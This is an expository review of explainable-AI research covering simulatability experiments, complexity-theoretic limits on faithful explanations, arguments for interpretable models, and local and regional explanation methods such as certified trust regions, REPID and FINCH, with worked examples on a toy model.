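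The volunteers' written reasons suggest why the explanations helped only in some cases. Volunteers did well when an explanation stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the new question. But some changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a plausible detail in the explanation. In one such case, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred from this how GPT-4 would judge police officers.

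GPT-4's explanations were a few sentences of prose, so readers didn't have to hold five variables in mind. A volunteer could understand every word and still be unable to predict the model, because the text left out what GPT-4 would do when the question changed. An explanation can therefore fail even when it fits easily in working memory. The confidence scores also show that asking people whether they understand a model is a poor substitute for testing them.

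### Language models as readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers instead ask a language model to read the explanation and predict the black box's outputs. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) does this for explanations that describe a text classifier in terms of concepts. These explanations come from inside the network, not from sampling its outputs, but the test would work for either kind.

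The language model first reads a description of the task, with or without a general explanation of the classifier. It then sees some examples with the classifier's predictions, and possibly an explanation of each one. Finally, it predicts the classifier's output for new texts that come without explanations. Its accuracy is the explanation's score. The main experiment covered 24,560 combinations of datasets, classifiers, explanation methods and other settings, and cost about seven dollars. *ConSim* presents the results as an approximation and a guide to which human studies are worth running, not as a replacement for them.

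A good score may have little to do with the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues repeated the test in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026) with more datasets and more kinds of explanation, including attributions from LIME. When they gave the language model only a description of the task and the names of the classes, it still predicted more than 70% of the classifier's outputs on several datasets.

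Half of the test texts were ones that the classifier had got wrong. A reader that simply gave the true answer every time would therefore score 50%. If *e* is the share of the classifier's mistakes that the reader reproduces, a score of 70% requires

$$0.5 + 0.5\,e \ge 0.7, \qquad e \ge 0.4$$

The language model matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its predictions. Perhaps the same texts are difficult for both models.

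Adding explanations improved the scores only slightly for three of the four language models, and the fourth showed a different pattern. The quality of the explanation did not always matter. For a classifier that sorts short biographies by profession, one method described "dentist" with terms such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another used a concept made up of words such as "scholarship" and "professor", which counted against "dentist". Both explanations scored 71.2% on a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons. The 2026 paper suggests that the language models mostly classified the texts themselves, but it does not establish that they ignored the explanations.

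*ConSim* had tried to prevent this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so the reader has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues tested this remedy with an "explanation" that only revealed the missing name, for instance by linking Class_0 to "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier works, yet it scored higher than every real explanation method.

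The language models in these tests had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at doing the task without them. To make this shortcut less useful, the 2026 paper recommends including more of the classifier's mistakes and using tasks that the language model can't easily solve from its own knowledge.

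People, too, can answer correctly without relying on the explanation. Hong and Roth's volunteers were right 61.4% of the time before they saw any explanation, presumably because they used their own knowledge and GPT-4's first answer. An experiment on people therefore also needs a group or a round without explanations. Otherwise, researchers will credit the explanation with what the participants already knew.

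There is also direct evidence that language models and people read explanations differently. Hong and Roth gave their test to both volunteers and two language models. Across explanations from three different models, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker of the two language models and 15 for the stronger, compared with two points for people on a smaller set of questions. The language models could also decline to predict, so part of their improvement may come from answering more often. On the questions that people had answered, a language model made the same yes-or-no prediction as the volunteers only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

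A language model would be a poor stand-in for people in a test of human limits, even if it used every word of an explanation. It can process a list of 200 coefficients at once, and its success would show that the list contains enough information to predict the black-box model. Only an experiment with people can show whether a person could extract that information.

A language model may be more useful as an assistant. A doctor could ask what would happen to a patient's risk score if the patient lost ten kilos, and software could query the black box and report the answer. The doctor wouldn't have to study a surface or keep the interactions in mind. A ticket machine does the same for the railway with 44,850 fares, giving travellers the right price for any journey without their having to see the full table.

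But the traveller learns only the fares they ask for, so they will miss an absurd fare between two stations unless they happen to request that journey. The analysts noticed the glucose valley because they saw it on a curve, though they had not thought to ask about it. Software could also search for such oddities, but it would need a rule for what counts as odd, and a person would still have to read the results.

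## Can a short explanation be completely faithful?

An analyst who has a model's complete code and can run it on every input faces no sampling error and has no doubt about what the model does. But a description short enough for someone else to read still may not reproduce every output. The length of the shortest exact description depends on the model, and computer science has a measure for it.

### The shortest program

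The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Similarly, the complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A text that repeats "01" a million times has two million characters, but one line of code can print it, so its complexity is low.

The example model can be written as a program with little more than the line `return x1 + 3*x2*x3`. That line is 19 characters, or 152 bits at eight bits per character, so the model's complexity is at most a few hundred bits. A neural network with a billion parameters that had learned exactly this function would have the same low complexity, because a model's complexity depends only on the function it computes.

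A function's complexity hardly depends on the programming language either. An interpreter of fixed length can run programs from one language in another, so switching languages changes every function's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits.

However, no program can compute the measure for every function. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could. With a few extra lines, it could go through all functions in order, find the first with a complexity above a million bits, and compute that function. The extended program would still be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would compute a function that no program of that length can. So an analyst can prove that a model has a short exact description by finding one, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists.

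### Most functions have no short description

It is much easier to show that short descriptions are rare. A yes/no function of 20 binary features has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. A table with one bit for each input describes the function completely, and every way of filling in the table gives a different function, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions.

There are 2^1001 − 1 descriptions of up to 1,000 bits, counting one of length zero, two of length one, four of length two and so on. Each describes at most one function, so fewer than one function in 2^1,047,575 has an exact description this short. Fewer than one in 512 has an exact description even ten bits shorter than the full table.

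Allowing errors doesn't help much. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) considers a function picked at random. Any given program agrees with it on about half of the inputs, and the chance of a much better match shrinks exponentially with the number of possible inputs. For 20 features, the same calculation shows that almost no function has a description of up to 1,000 bits that is right for more than 52% of inputs.

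Rao also states, too strongly, that every description noticeably shorter than the full table gets at least a quarter of a random function's outputs wrong. An analyst could list 60% of the table and answer "no" for the rest, which takes about 629,000 bits and is wrong for only about 20% of inputs. The proof works for descriptions up to about 18% of the table's length, or 189,000 bits here.

The counting argument shows that not every model can have a short exact description, but it can't show that a particular trained model lacks one. If someone fills in a table by tossing coins, knowing 90% of the entries doesn't help you guess the rest. But a model that predicts new cases well must have captured some regularity, and regularity can make a description shorter.

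### The complexity gap

Rao's complexity gap theorem applies to individual models. If an explanation's complexity is lower than the model's by more than a small constant, the two must differ on at least one input. Otherwise, the explanation's program would also compute the model, so the model's complexity would be no higher than the explanation's. A completely faithful explanation therefore needs as many bits as the shortest program for the model.

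An explanation that disagrees with the model on one input may still be good enough, because that input may not matter. Suppose a model with 20 binary features follows a rule that takes 500 bits to write down, except at 1,000 random inputs, where it gives the opposite answer. Listing the exceptions takes about 11,500 more bits. The rule alone is less than a twentieth as long as the full description, but it matches the model on 99.9% of inputs.

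The theorem doesn't show which inputs the explanation gets wrong. The 1,000 exceptions could be combinations of features that never occur, or they could be the patients who take two particular drugs together. A large gap in complexity is a reason to look for errors, but it doesn't measure how much harm they do.

### Features, neighbourhoods and length

Rao also studies how the length of an explanation grows with the number of features. If a model's output can't change faster than a rate *L*, an explanation accurate to within δ for all *d* features needs at most about

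$$\left(\frac{L}{\delta}\right)^d \log\frac{L}{\delta}$$

bits. The explanation behind this formula is a grid like the one used earlier to count queries, with one stored output per cell.

The formula is an upper bound, so it shows that this many bits are enough but doesn't rule out a shorter explanation. Rao's lower bound grows only in proportion to *d*.

A counting argument shows that describing the hardest smooth functions takes exponentially many bits. Divide the input space into a grid of 5^*d* cells, five per feature, and put either a small bump or a small dip in each, 0.1 high or deep at the centre and fading to zero at the edges. This gives 2^(5^*d*) functions, all of which satisfy the earlier smoothness rule. Any two of them differ by 0.2 somewhere, so no explanation can be less than 0.1 away from both everywhere. Each function therefore needs its own explanation, and some of those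 explanations must be about 5^*d* bits long. But a model that adds up 20 simple curves is also smooth, and 20 short formulas describe it completely.

Narrowing the scope can make an explanation much shorter. In a small enough neighbourhood, the output barely changes, so a single number is an accurate explanation. Rao concludes that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of *Lr*/δ, where *r* is the neighbourhood's radius. The proof is sound when one number fits the whole neighbourhood. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof divides the space into smaller regions and uses a program that returns the right number for each, but it leaves out the bits needed to store those numbers.

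In the example model, the output at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is 1.25. The explanation "about 1.25" is accurate to within 0.1 only if no feature changes by more than about 0.025, a range that covers one input in 68,000. A linear formula with four numbers is equally accurate for changes of up to 0.18, which covers one input in 164. The full formula is hardly longer than the linear one and is exact everywhere. Local explanations can be much shorter than global ones, but how much shorter depends on the model.

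Explanations can also be shorter when real data occupies only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Rao gives the example of data that has 1,000 features but lies close to a ten-dimensional surface. The exponent in the bound then falls from 1,000 to ten, but the explanation is reliable only for inputs near that surface.

### Four conditions that conflict

Rao's model returns one fixed output per input. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, extend the argument to models that choose their outputs partly at random, as language models do. They conclude that four conditions cannot hold together:

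- The environment is complex, meaning that no short program produces the right outputs from the inputs.
- The model performs well.
- The explanation is interpretable.
- The explanation is completely faithful, so that a fixed program can calculate from it the probability of every output as precisely as anyone likes.

They measure performance by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability *Q*(*y* | *x*) that the model gives to the right output *y* for the input *x*. Its logarithm is zero if the model is certain of the right answer and grows as that answer becomes less likely. In place of interpretability they use shortness, since people can't take in an explanation that is too long. They then prove that, up to small terms,

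$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 Q(Y \mid X)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{length of explanation}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[C(Y \mid X)\right]$$

The length is in bits, and *C*(*Y* | *X*) is the length of the shortest program that turns the input into the right output.

The proof turns the explanation into such a program. Someone who has the input and a completely faithful explanation can calculate the probability of every output. A standard coding method then gives each output *y* a code word about −log₂ *Q*(*y* | *x*) bits long, so likely outputs get short code words. The explanation and the code word are enough to reproduce *y*, so together they can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so.

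For example, suppose the right answer to a question is a text with a complexity of 10,000 bits, and the model gives it a probability of 2^(−2000). The code word takes about 2,000 bits, so the explanation needs about 8,000 bits, or roughly 1,000 characters, which is short enough to read in a minute.

This example also shows a weakness in the result. A program can always produce an output by storing it, so the right-hand side is never much larger than the output. For a model that answers yes or no, the right-hand side is at most one bit plus a constant, so the inequality places no real limit on the explanation. Even for a language model, the minimum length it sets for an explanation of one response is at most about the length of the response.

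The inequality becomes much stronger if we treat many inputs as one. Suppose a model answers requests for telephone numbers in a town with 10,000 subscribers, and the seven-digit numbers follow no pattern. We can treat a list of all the subscribers as a single input. The right output is then 70,000 digits long, with a complexity of about 232,500 bits. If the model always gives the right number, the logarithm of its perplexity is zero, so a completely faithful explanation has to contain the whole directory. The record for memorizing pi, which Suzuki and Wang cite as an example of the limits of human memory, is also 70,000 digits.

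Complexity that comes from chance doesn't force explanations to be long. A thousand tosses of a fair coin typically have a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but a model that gives heads and tails equal chances can't be improved, and one sentence explains it completely. The inequality still holds, because the logarithm of the perplexity is 1,000 bits. Good performance in the second condition must therefore mean low perplexity, not just the best performance possible. Suzuki and Wang show that the result would be trivial if they measured the environment by its entropy (average unpredictability), because the first term alone is always at least that large. An environment forces explanations to be long only if it contains many details that a model can learn but no short program can generate.

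Human language is probably like this. Suzuki and Wang point out that nobody could generate good text by computer until large language models arrived, which suggests that no short program can do it. They present this as a hypothesis because the complexity of a rich environment, such as language, can't realistically be calculated.

Seeing the model's internal states would not avoid the problem. The proof also applies if the analyst counts those states as part of the model's output, and the explanation then has even more to reproduce.

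### Short is not the same as understandable

A model's own code and parameters are a completely faithful explanation, but an unreadable one. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a fairly small language model, with seven billion parameters stored at eight bits each, contains 56 billion bits. Someone reading day and night at a normal speed would get through about four billion bits a year, so the whole model would take 14 years.

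A short explanation doesn't guarantee understanding either. A program of a few hundred characters can print a million digits of pi, but someone who had memorized the program would still have to run it to find the millionth digit. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, which Suzuki and Wang list as a limitation of their work. Running time matters to a person who wants to predict a model's output, because they have to do the calculation somehow.

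A proof of impossibility can safely use shortness in place of interpretability if interpretable explanations have to be short, because ruling out every short explanation then rules out every interpretable one. But a regulator who only limited the length of explanations could end up with short ones that nobody understands.

In the telephone example, "the model looks the name up in the directory" is for most purposes a better explanation than the directory itself, although it doesn't reproduce any of the numbers. Suzuki and Wang accept such explanations and recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its application. They leave open how long an explanation has to be if it is faithful only most of the time.

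### Replacing the black box

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues, without mathematics, that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. This overlooks large models that compute something simple, for which a short exact explanation may exist. For such a model, Rudin would advise using the short explanation instead, which is reasonable.

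Rudin also objects that an explanation can match a model's outputs for the wrong reasons. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model, with race as a feature, to the commercial reoffending score COMPAS. It concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A surrogate that predicts "arrest" because someone is black could agree with the score for most real defendants and still misdescribe how it works. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. A completely faithful explanation could not have this flaw, since it would also have to match the model on inputs where the usual correlation between race and criminal history doesn't hold.

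For decisions with high stakes, Rudin recommends models that people can read from the start. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules predicted arrests within two years about as accurately. It predicts an arrest if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- of any age with more than three earlier offences.

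Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in the data. Simple rules also reduce clerical errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

The three rules don't explain COMPAS, and they may disagree with it about many defendants. They avoid the complexity gap because the model that makes the decision is itself simple. If they are as accurate as a far longer model, the extra length adds little accuracy, and Suzuki and Wang's first condition doesn't hold in any practical sense.

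Like Krause and colleagues, Rudin denies that there has to be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but draws the opposite conclusion about black boxes. Rudin's evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. Different algorithms varied by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find faults in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

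The best reply is that this works for some tasks but not others. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) notes that many developers see a clear advantage for deep networks in image recognition, translation and games. Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can make such models somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy. Rudin also accepts that some high-stakes tasks might need a complete black box, but reports never having come across such a task. That experience was mainly with structured data such as medical and criminal records. Nobody has a set of readable rules that performs as well as a general-purpose language model.

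### Useful falsehoods

Fleisher accepts that explanations of black boxes are imperfect but denies that this makes them worthless. Fleisher is responding to what he calls the rationalization objection. The objection is that a surrogate such as LIME's linear model can't provide much understanding, because it computes a different function from the black box and sometimes gives different answers. Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, call the result "ersatz understanding".

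Fleisher argues that an explanation can give real understanding even if it differs from the model and describes it imperfectly. Scientists often use idealizations, which are deliberate distortions that make a theory simpler. Newton's mechanics is strictly false, but students who learn it gain a real understanding of why objects fall. Understanding comes in degrees, and on Fleisher's account people have it if they grasp what causes what and can use that information. LIME once showed that a model for telling wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background. A developer could see from this that the model would fail on other photographs, even if LIME's surrogate did not reproduce every output.

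The comparison with science doesn't show that any particular explanation is a good idealization. *Idealization and Explainable AI*, a conference talk that makes the same argument, claims only that surrogates serve as idealizations "when things go well". Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks how anyone can tell whether things have gone well, and starts with two cases from science.

The ideal gas law ignores interactions between gas particles, which have almost no effect on the relation between pressure, volume and temperature when pressure is low and temperature is high. Physicists can confirm this by adding correction terms and seeing that they are tiny. At high pressure the law fails, and physicists use a different one.

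In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM used a nitrogen pollution model in which deposits from roads spread only five kilometres, while those from farms spread much further. This simplification saved computation but shifted blame from motorways to farms, and the institute later removed it.

Both models contained falsehoods, but only the pollution model distorted something that made a difference to the result. Sullivan takes this distinction from an influential philosophical theory of idealization, uses it to test explanations of black boxes, and finds that leading methods for measuring feature importance often fail. So do counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision.

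Partial dependence curves are much like the gas law, but they leave out interactions between features instead of particles. When a model's main effects reproduce nearly all of its output, a set of these curves can be a good idealization. In the example model, however, the flat curve for x₂ leaves out the interaction that matters. We can tell these cases apart with the earlier check of how much of the output the curves reproduce, much as the correction terms show whether the gas law is a good idealization for a particular gas.

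Fleisher could reply that Sullivan's results are a reason to choose explanations more carefully, not to give up on them. The right distortion also depends on the explanation's purpose. Sullivan cites the London Underground map, which straightens the lines and distorts the tunnels' layout. The map is excellent for planning where to change trains, but it could badly mislead someone estimating walking distances. Similarly, a rough surrogate may be accurate enough for a developer looking for faults but not for a person contesting a decision.

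### What the law could ask for

Rao concludes that no regulation can achieve unrestricted AI capabilities, understandable explanations and negligible error in those explanations at the same time. Regulators would have to limit how complex models can be, accept errors in explanations or give up on explanations that people can understand.

The proof does not fully support this, because it rules out an error of zero but not a negligible one. Its lower bound on the error is the smallest possible difference between two outputs. For a risk score in whole points, that is one point for one patient, however complex the model is.

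Rao advises regulators to specify how complex an explanation may be, how much error it may have and what purpose it serves, with stricter error limits where the risks are higher. This advice doesn't depend on the proof. A demand for "full explainability" specifies none of these things. Rao also suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may be contradictory, because it requires both accuracy and explanations. But the phrase Rao quotes is "sufficient transparency", and an explanation can be sufficient without being complete.

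Suzuki and Wang advise governments to assume that explanations of AI will always be incomplete. This advice is sensible for language models but too lenient for systems like COMPAS. A company selling a complicated score could cite the theorem to excuse an incomplete explanation, even if three rules would work equally well and serve as their own complete explanation.

Rudin aims two proposals at such companies. The stronger one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. But someone has to find that model, which can be computationally hard, and a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. Rudin also warns that applying the ban too broadly could discourage companies from useful work. The weaker proposal avoids some of these problems by requiring companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Companies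 would at least have to try building interpretable models, and others could judge whether the black box's extra accuracy is worth having.

Rudin worries that the law demands too little of explanations, unlike Rao, who worries that it may demand the impossible. European data protection rules are often read as giving people a right to an explanation, but Rudin notes that it is unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. Fleisher's defence of idealization does not justify giving people a false answer. If a bank tells an applicant that their income was too low, that needs to be the real reason for the decision.

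A bank can explain a rejection faithfully without describing its whole model. "With $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified" is short, and one query can confirm that it is true of the model. It is completely faithful for the only two inputs it covers, the real application and the altered one. But it leaves out any other change that would have worked, including one the applicant might have found easier.

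## Where should the detail go when it cannot all be shown?

Unlike the bank's sentence about debt, an explanation that covers many inputs can seldom be both short and exact, so the analyst has to decide where to spend the little detail that a reader will take in. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) writes this as a minimization problem. In simplified form, the analyst looks for the explanation *g* with the smallest value of

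$$\text{misfit}(g) + \lambda \cdot \text{complexity}(g)$$

where λ is the price of extra complexity. Querying the model can't determine λ, because it depends on the reader. A developer with a free afternoon can accept far more complexity than a patient with two minutes.

### A smaller scope

Covering fewer inputs can reduce the misfit without adding complexity. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) calls the size of an explanation's scope its coverage, and studies how it trades off against fidelity and complexity.

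Researchers trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and picked one input to explain. They drew a circle around it, queried the network on 2,000 random inputs inside the circle and fitted a linear classifier to the outputs. Then they repeated this with smaller circles. The classifier matched the network more accurately as the circle shrank, until the improvement levelled off.

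The explanation also changed. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones. Sampling noise did not cause this, because the average coefficient still changed sign as the radius grew when Poyiadzi and colleagues refitted the surrogate 500 times at each radius. Both signs are correct for their own circles, so readers can learn very little from a coefficient without knowing its radius.

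Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest showing the results for a range of radii instead of choosing one. The reader can then see where a coefficient changes sign, but has to read a curve for each coefficient instead of a single number. Shrinking the circle until the fit is nearly perfect would produce an explanation that holds only in a tiny region, which is of little use.

### How far an explanation holds

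An analyst can also keep the explanation fixed and measure its scope. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the largest box around an input in which an explanation stays within a chosen tolerance of the model. The search works as follows:

1. Choose a tolerance, such as an error of 0.25, and a first box.
2. Query the model on a sample of inputs from the box and compare each output with the explanation's prediction.
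3. If every error is within the tolerance, certify the box and try a wider one.
4. If any error is too large, try a width halfway between this box and the last certified one.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, report the widest certified box.

In the example model, the linear explanation at the point (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has slopes of 1, 1.5 and 1.5. Its error is 3u₂u₃, where u₂ and u₃ are the distances from that point along the second and third inputs, so the largest error in a box of half-width *h* around the point is 3*h*². If the error must stay within 0.25, the half-width can be at most about 0.29, and a box of that size contains one input in 42.

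The certificate is only probabilistic, because a sample can miss the inputs where the error exceeds the tolerance. In a box with a half-width of 0.30, these make up about 0.28% of inputs. A hundred random queries would miss all of them 76% of the time, and 1,000 queries would miss them 6% of the time. Missing them would do little harm here, since the largest error is 0.27 and the tolerance is 0.25. But a sample could just as easily miss a narrow spike in the model that causes a much larger error. Two of Dhurandhar and colleagues' three sampling strategies reduce this risk by clustering queries around sampled points, and one of these concentrates on the points with the worst fit nearby.

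They tested the strategies on an artificial function for which the correct half-width was 1 divided by the number of features. With 10,000 queries per box, all three strategies came within 20% of the correct value for 10, 100 and 1,000 features. With ten features and only ten queries, one strategy certified a half-width of 0.142 when the correct value was 0.1.

An analyst can also use a certified box to decide when to reuse an explanation. On credit data with 23 features, Dhurandhar and colleagues saved about 80% of the queries by reusing LIME's explanations for nearby applicants. To do this, they relaxed the rule and counted an applicant as covered if the applicant's values for the 60% of features that LIME ranked highest fell inside the box. The reused explanations still met the fidelity threshold for most of these applicants.

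LIME's boxes were typically much wider than SHAP's. For one applicant, though, LIME's error exceeded the tolerance even at the applicant's own record, so LIME's explanation got no certified box, while SHAP's did. A wide box and a good fit at the centre are separate strengths, and the tolerance determines which matters more.

Certification gives the reader only one more number to read, the half-width, which indicates how precise the explanation is. Most explanations don't include this information.

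### Splitting the inputs into regions

A narrow explanation covers few inputs, and a global one averages over differences between inputs. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) proposes regional explanations, which fall between the two. A regional explanation identifies a group of inputs that the model treats alike, gives a short rule for membership, and describes how the model behaves on that group. For a model of bicycle rentals, the global explanation might be that warm weather increases rentals, and the regional one that it does so mainly at weekends.

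VINE finds such groups by clustering ICE curves with similar slopes. For each cluster, it looks for the split on one feature, such as "temperature above 20 degrees", that best separates the cluster from all other rows. Finally, it merges clusters with similar splits.

In *REPID*, Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) object that VINE requires the analyst to choose the number of clusters and that its rules can overlap. They trained a random forest on data in which the slope for one feature was −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on two other features. With two clusters, VINE separated the curves sensibly. When it started with five clusters and merged them into three, some groups still contained curves of very different shapes.

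REPID reverses the order and starts from the rules. It centres every ICE curve, tries every possible split on every other feature, and keeps the split that makes the curves within each group most alike. It then splits each group in the same way. The resulting regions can't overlap, and each has a readable rule. Splitting existing ICE curves takes no further queries to the model.

In the example model, REPID would split the curves for x₂ at x₃ = 0. In the upper half, x₃ averages 0.5, so the flat curve becomes a line with a slope of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and in the lower half the slope is −1.5. A decision tree fitted to the outputs would gain nothing from this split, but REPID can find it because it compares the shapes of the curves, which already show the interaction.

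What the two lines still miss is 3x₂(x₃ − 0.5) in the upper half and its mirror image in the lower half. Since x₃ has a variance of 1/12 within each half, the unexplained variance is

$$9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{12} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The total variance is 4/3, so the lines for x₂ and the curve for x₁ leave 19% of it unexplained, compared with 75% before the split. With *K* equal regions, the unexplained variance is 1/*K*². The table assumes 100 background rows in total.

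| Regions | Slopes for x₂ | Variance unexplained | Typical misfit | Typical sampling error in a slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75% | 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | −1.5 and 1.5 | 19% | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 4 | −2.25, −0.75, 0.75 and 2.25 | 4.7% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 8 | eight, from −2.63 to 2.63 | 1.2% | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The slopes become more precise even though each line averages fewer rows. The rows within a region are more alike, which outweighs their smaller number. Splitting on x₁, the wrong feature, would leave the misfit unchanged and raise the sampling error to 0.24.

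The number of regions depends on λ. If the penalty for each region is 0.3, in the units of the mean squared error, two regions are best, and if it is 0.1, three are best.

REPID creates separate regions for each feature it explains, so an analyst with 20 features may get 20 different sets of rules. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduces GADGET, which instead looks for one set of regions that suits several features at once. GADGET also works with accumulated local effects and with plots of SHAP values. In one test, a neural network had learned that a feature's effect was 3 when x₃ was positive and −3 otherwise. The feature's global curve was almost flat, and a single split near x₃ = 0 removed nearly all the variation between rows. Two regions were enough because the effect jumped from one value to the other, whereas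 in the example model it changes gradually.

Herbinger and colleagues prove that enough splits will eliminate the interactions if GADGET is allowed to split on every feature involved. They also warn that deep splitting produces many regions that are hard to interpret. With 20 features and eight regions, there are 160 curves to read.

Splitting one feature at a time can also fail at the first split. For the model x₁x₂x₃, each ICE curve for x₁ has slope x₂x₃. Splitting on x₂ alone doesn't make the curves more alike, because x₃ still takes both signs in each half, and splitting on x₃ alone fails for the same reason. REPID stops when a split brings no improvement, so with exact averages it would stop immediately and leave the flat curve in place.

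### A richer form

Instead of adding regions, the analyst can fit a more flexible surrogate over the same scope. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, replace LIME's straight lines with regression splines, which can bend. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw neighbours directly from a ball around the input, with more of them where LIME's weights would be high.
2. Query the black box on each neighbour.
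3. Fit a sum of hinge functions, each of which is zero on one side of a chosen value and a straight line on the other. The fit can also include products of hinges.

A richer surrogate form helps only if it can represent what the linear form misses. In the example model, a linear surrogate's misfit in a small box comes entirely from the interaction between x₂ and x₃, so adding bends alone would not reduce it. Adding one product of two hinges to the linear terms removes the misfit completely.

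Shrestha and colleagues compared their spline method with LIME and with LEMON, which samples from the same kind of ball but fits a linear surrogate. They used five datasets, three kinds of black box and six neighbourhood widths. On average, LEMON's error was 47% below LIME's, so much of the gain came from better sampling. The splines' error was 32% below LEMON's and about 65% below LIME's. LEMON did better than the splines in only two of the 90 comparisons.

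These results concern fidelity and don't show whether readers understand the explanation, because Shrestha and colleagues report no test with readers. Their method's last step also adds up the coefficients of all the hinges that involve the same feature or interaction. A reader who sees only those totals can't see where the curve bends, so the explanation they get is less faithful than the surrogate itself.

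A surrogate with high fidelity can also miss the part of the model that matters. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to neural networks and found that some closely reproduced the networks' outputs but lost the networks' accuracy advantage over simpler models. In several cases, the surrogates predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. If a network's advantage lies in 5% of its variance, a surrogate that captures only the other 95% does not explain that advantage.

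### One condition at a time

A reader who cares about a single case doesn't need a full map of the interactions. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) presents a tool that shows interactions of any order for one case by adding conditions step by step.

FINCH's example is a prediction of bicycle rentals on a winter weekend. The first curve shows the average prediction for each hour over all rows and peaks at rush hour. The user then adds the day of the week, and FINCH draws a new curve from rows that resemble the current instance in that feature. An afternoon peak replaces the commuter peaks. Adding the season gives a third curve, for winter weekends. FINCH highlights the difference between the newest curve and the previous one, keeps the curve for all rows in grey and hides the rest, so the reader has at most three curves to compare.

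In the example model, the first curve for x₂ is flat. Adding x₃ as a condition, at an instance with x₃ = 0.5, gives a line with a slope of about 1.5. The reader has to choose another instance to see the opposite slope at x₃ = −0.5.

FINCH uses only real rows and queries the model once for each of them. This avoids impossible inputs but mixes the effects of correlated features. Kleinau and colleagues note that their curve for passenger class on the *Titanic* probably includes the effects of other privileges that first-class passengers had. A reader who wants to know what the model would do if only the class changed needs an ICE curve.

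Each further condition also leaves fewer matching rows. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 rows and the user sets conditions on five independent features, each with five equally common values. Only about three rows will match all five conditions. FINCH always includes at least the most similar 5% of rows, or 500 here, so nearly all of them differ from the instance on at least one of the five features. An attentive reader can notice this mismatch because FINCH displays how the selected rows are distributed.

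Five machine learning experts tried the tool, including one who had helped define its requirements. They gave it 82 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. They agreed that it helped them understand the model but were neutral on whether its explanations were complete. All five struggled with a view that separated a feature's main effect from its interactions, and only three eventually felt they understood it. Kleinau and colleagues did not compare the tool with another display, so the test can't show whether people predict what a model will do better with it.

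### Letting the reader choose

FINCH lets users choose which condition to add next. *A Visual Analytics Conceptual Framework for Explorable and Steerable Partial Dependence Analysis* (Angelini, Blasilli and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to the computation, so that the software calculates detailed results only where the user needs them.

The user starts with a ranked list of features and their partial dependence curves. For each curve, the software groups the underlying ICE curves by shape, for example into rising and falling ones, and the user judges whether the average represents them well. If it doesn't, the user finds the part of the feature's range where the average is misleading and requests a two-feature surface for that part alone. If the surface is inadequate, the user can add a third feature. An overview collects the results, using a curve wherever one is good enough.

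To compare the levels, the software averages a surface into a curve and reports the standard deviation of the values it averaged. In the example model, the surface for x₂ and x₃ averages to a flat line for x₂, with a standard deviation of 1.73 at each end. The standard deviation shows that the flat line is an average of widely differing outputs.

In a case study on diabetes data with eight features, the user needed all eight curves but only 13 of the 28 surfaces and two of the 56 three-feature combinations. Computing only these took two minutes instead of 32. The curve for age was almost flat, but the groups underneath it showed three trends, which together covered 37% of the rows.

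Angelini and colleagues also asked 11 researchers to analyse the same data with ordinary plots. Seven correctly named the two most influential features from the single-feature curves, but only four fully reached the expected conclusions after also seeing the surfaces. The extra detail made the task harder. The number who found it easy fell from seven to one, and several participants lost confidence in their choices.

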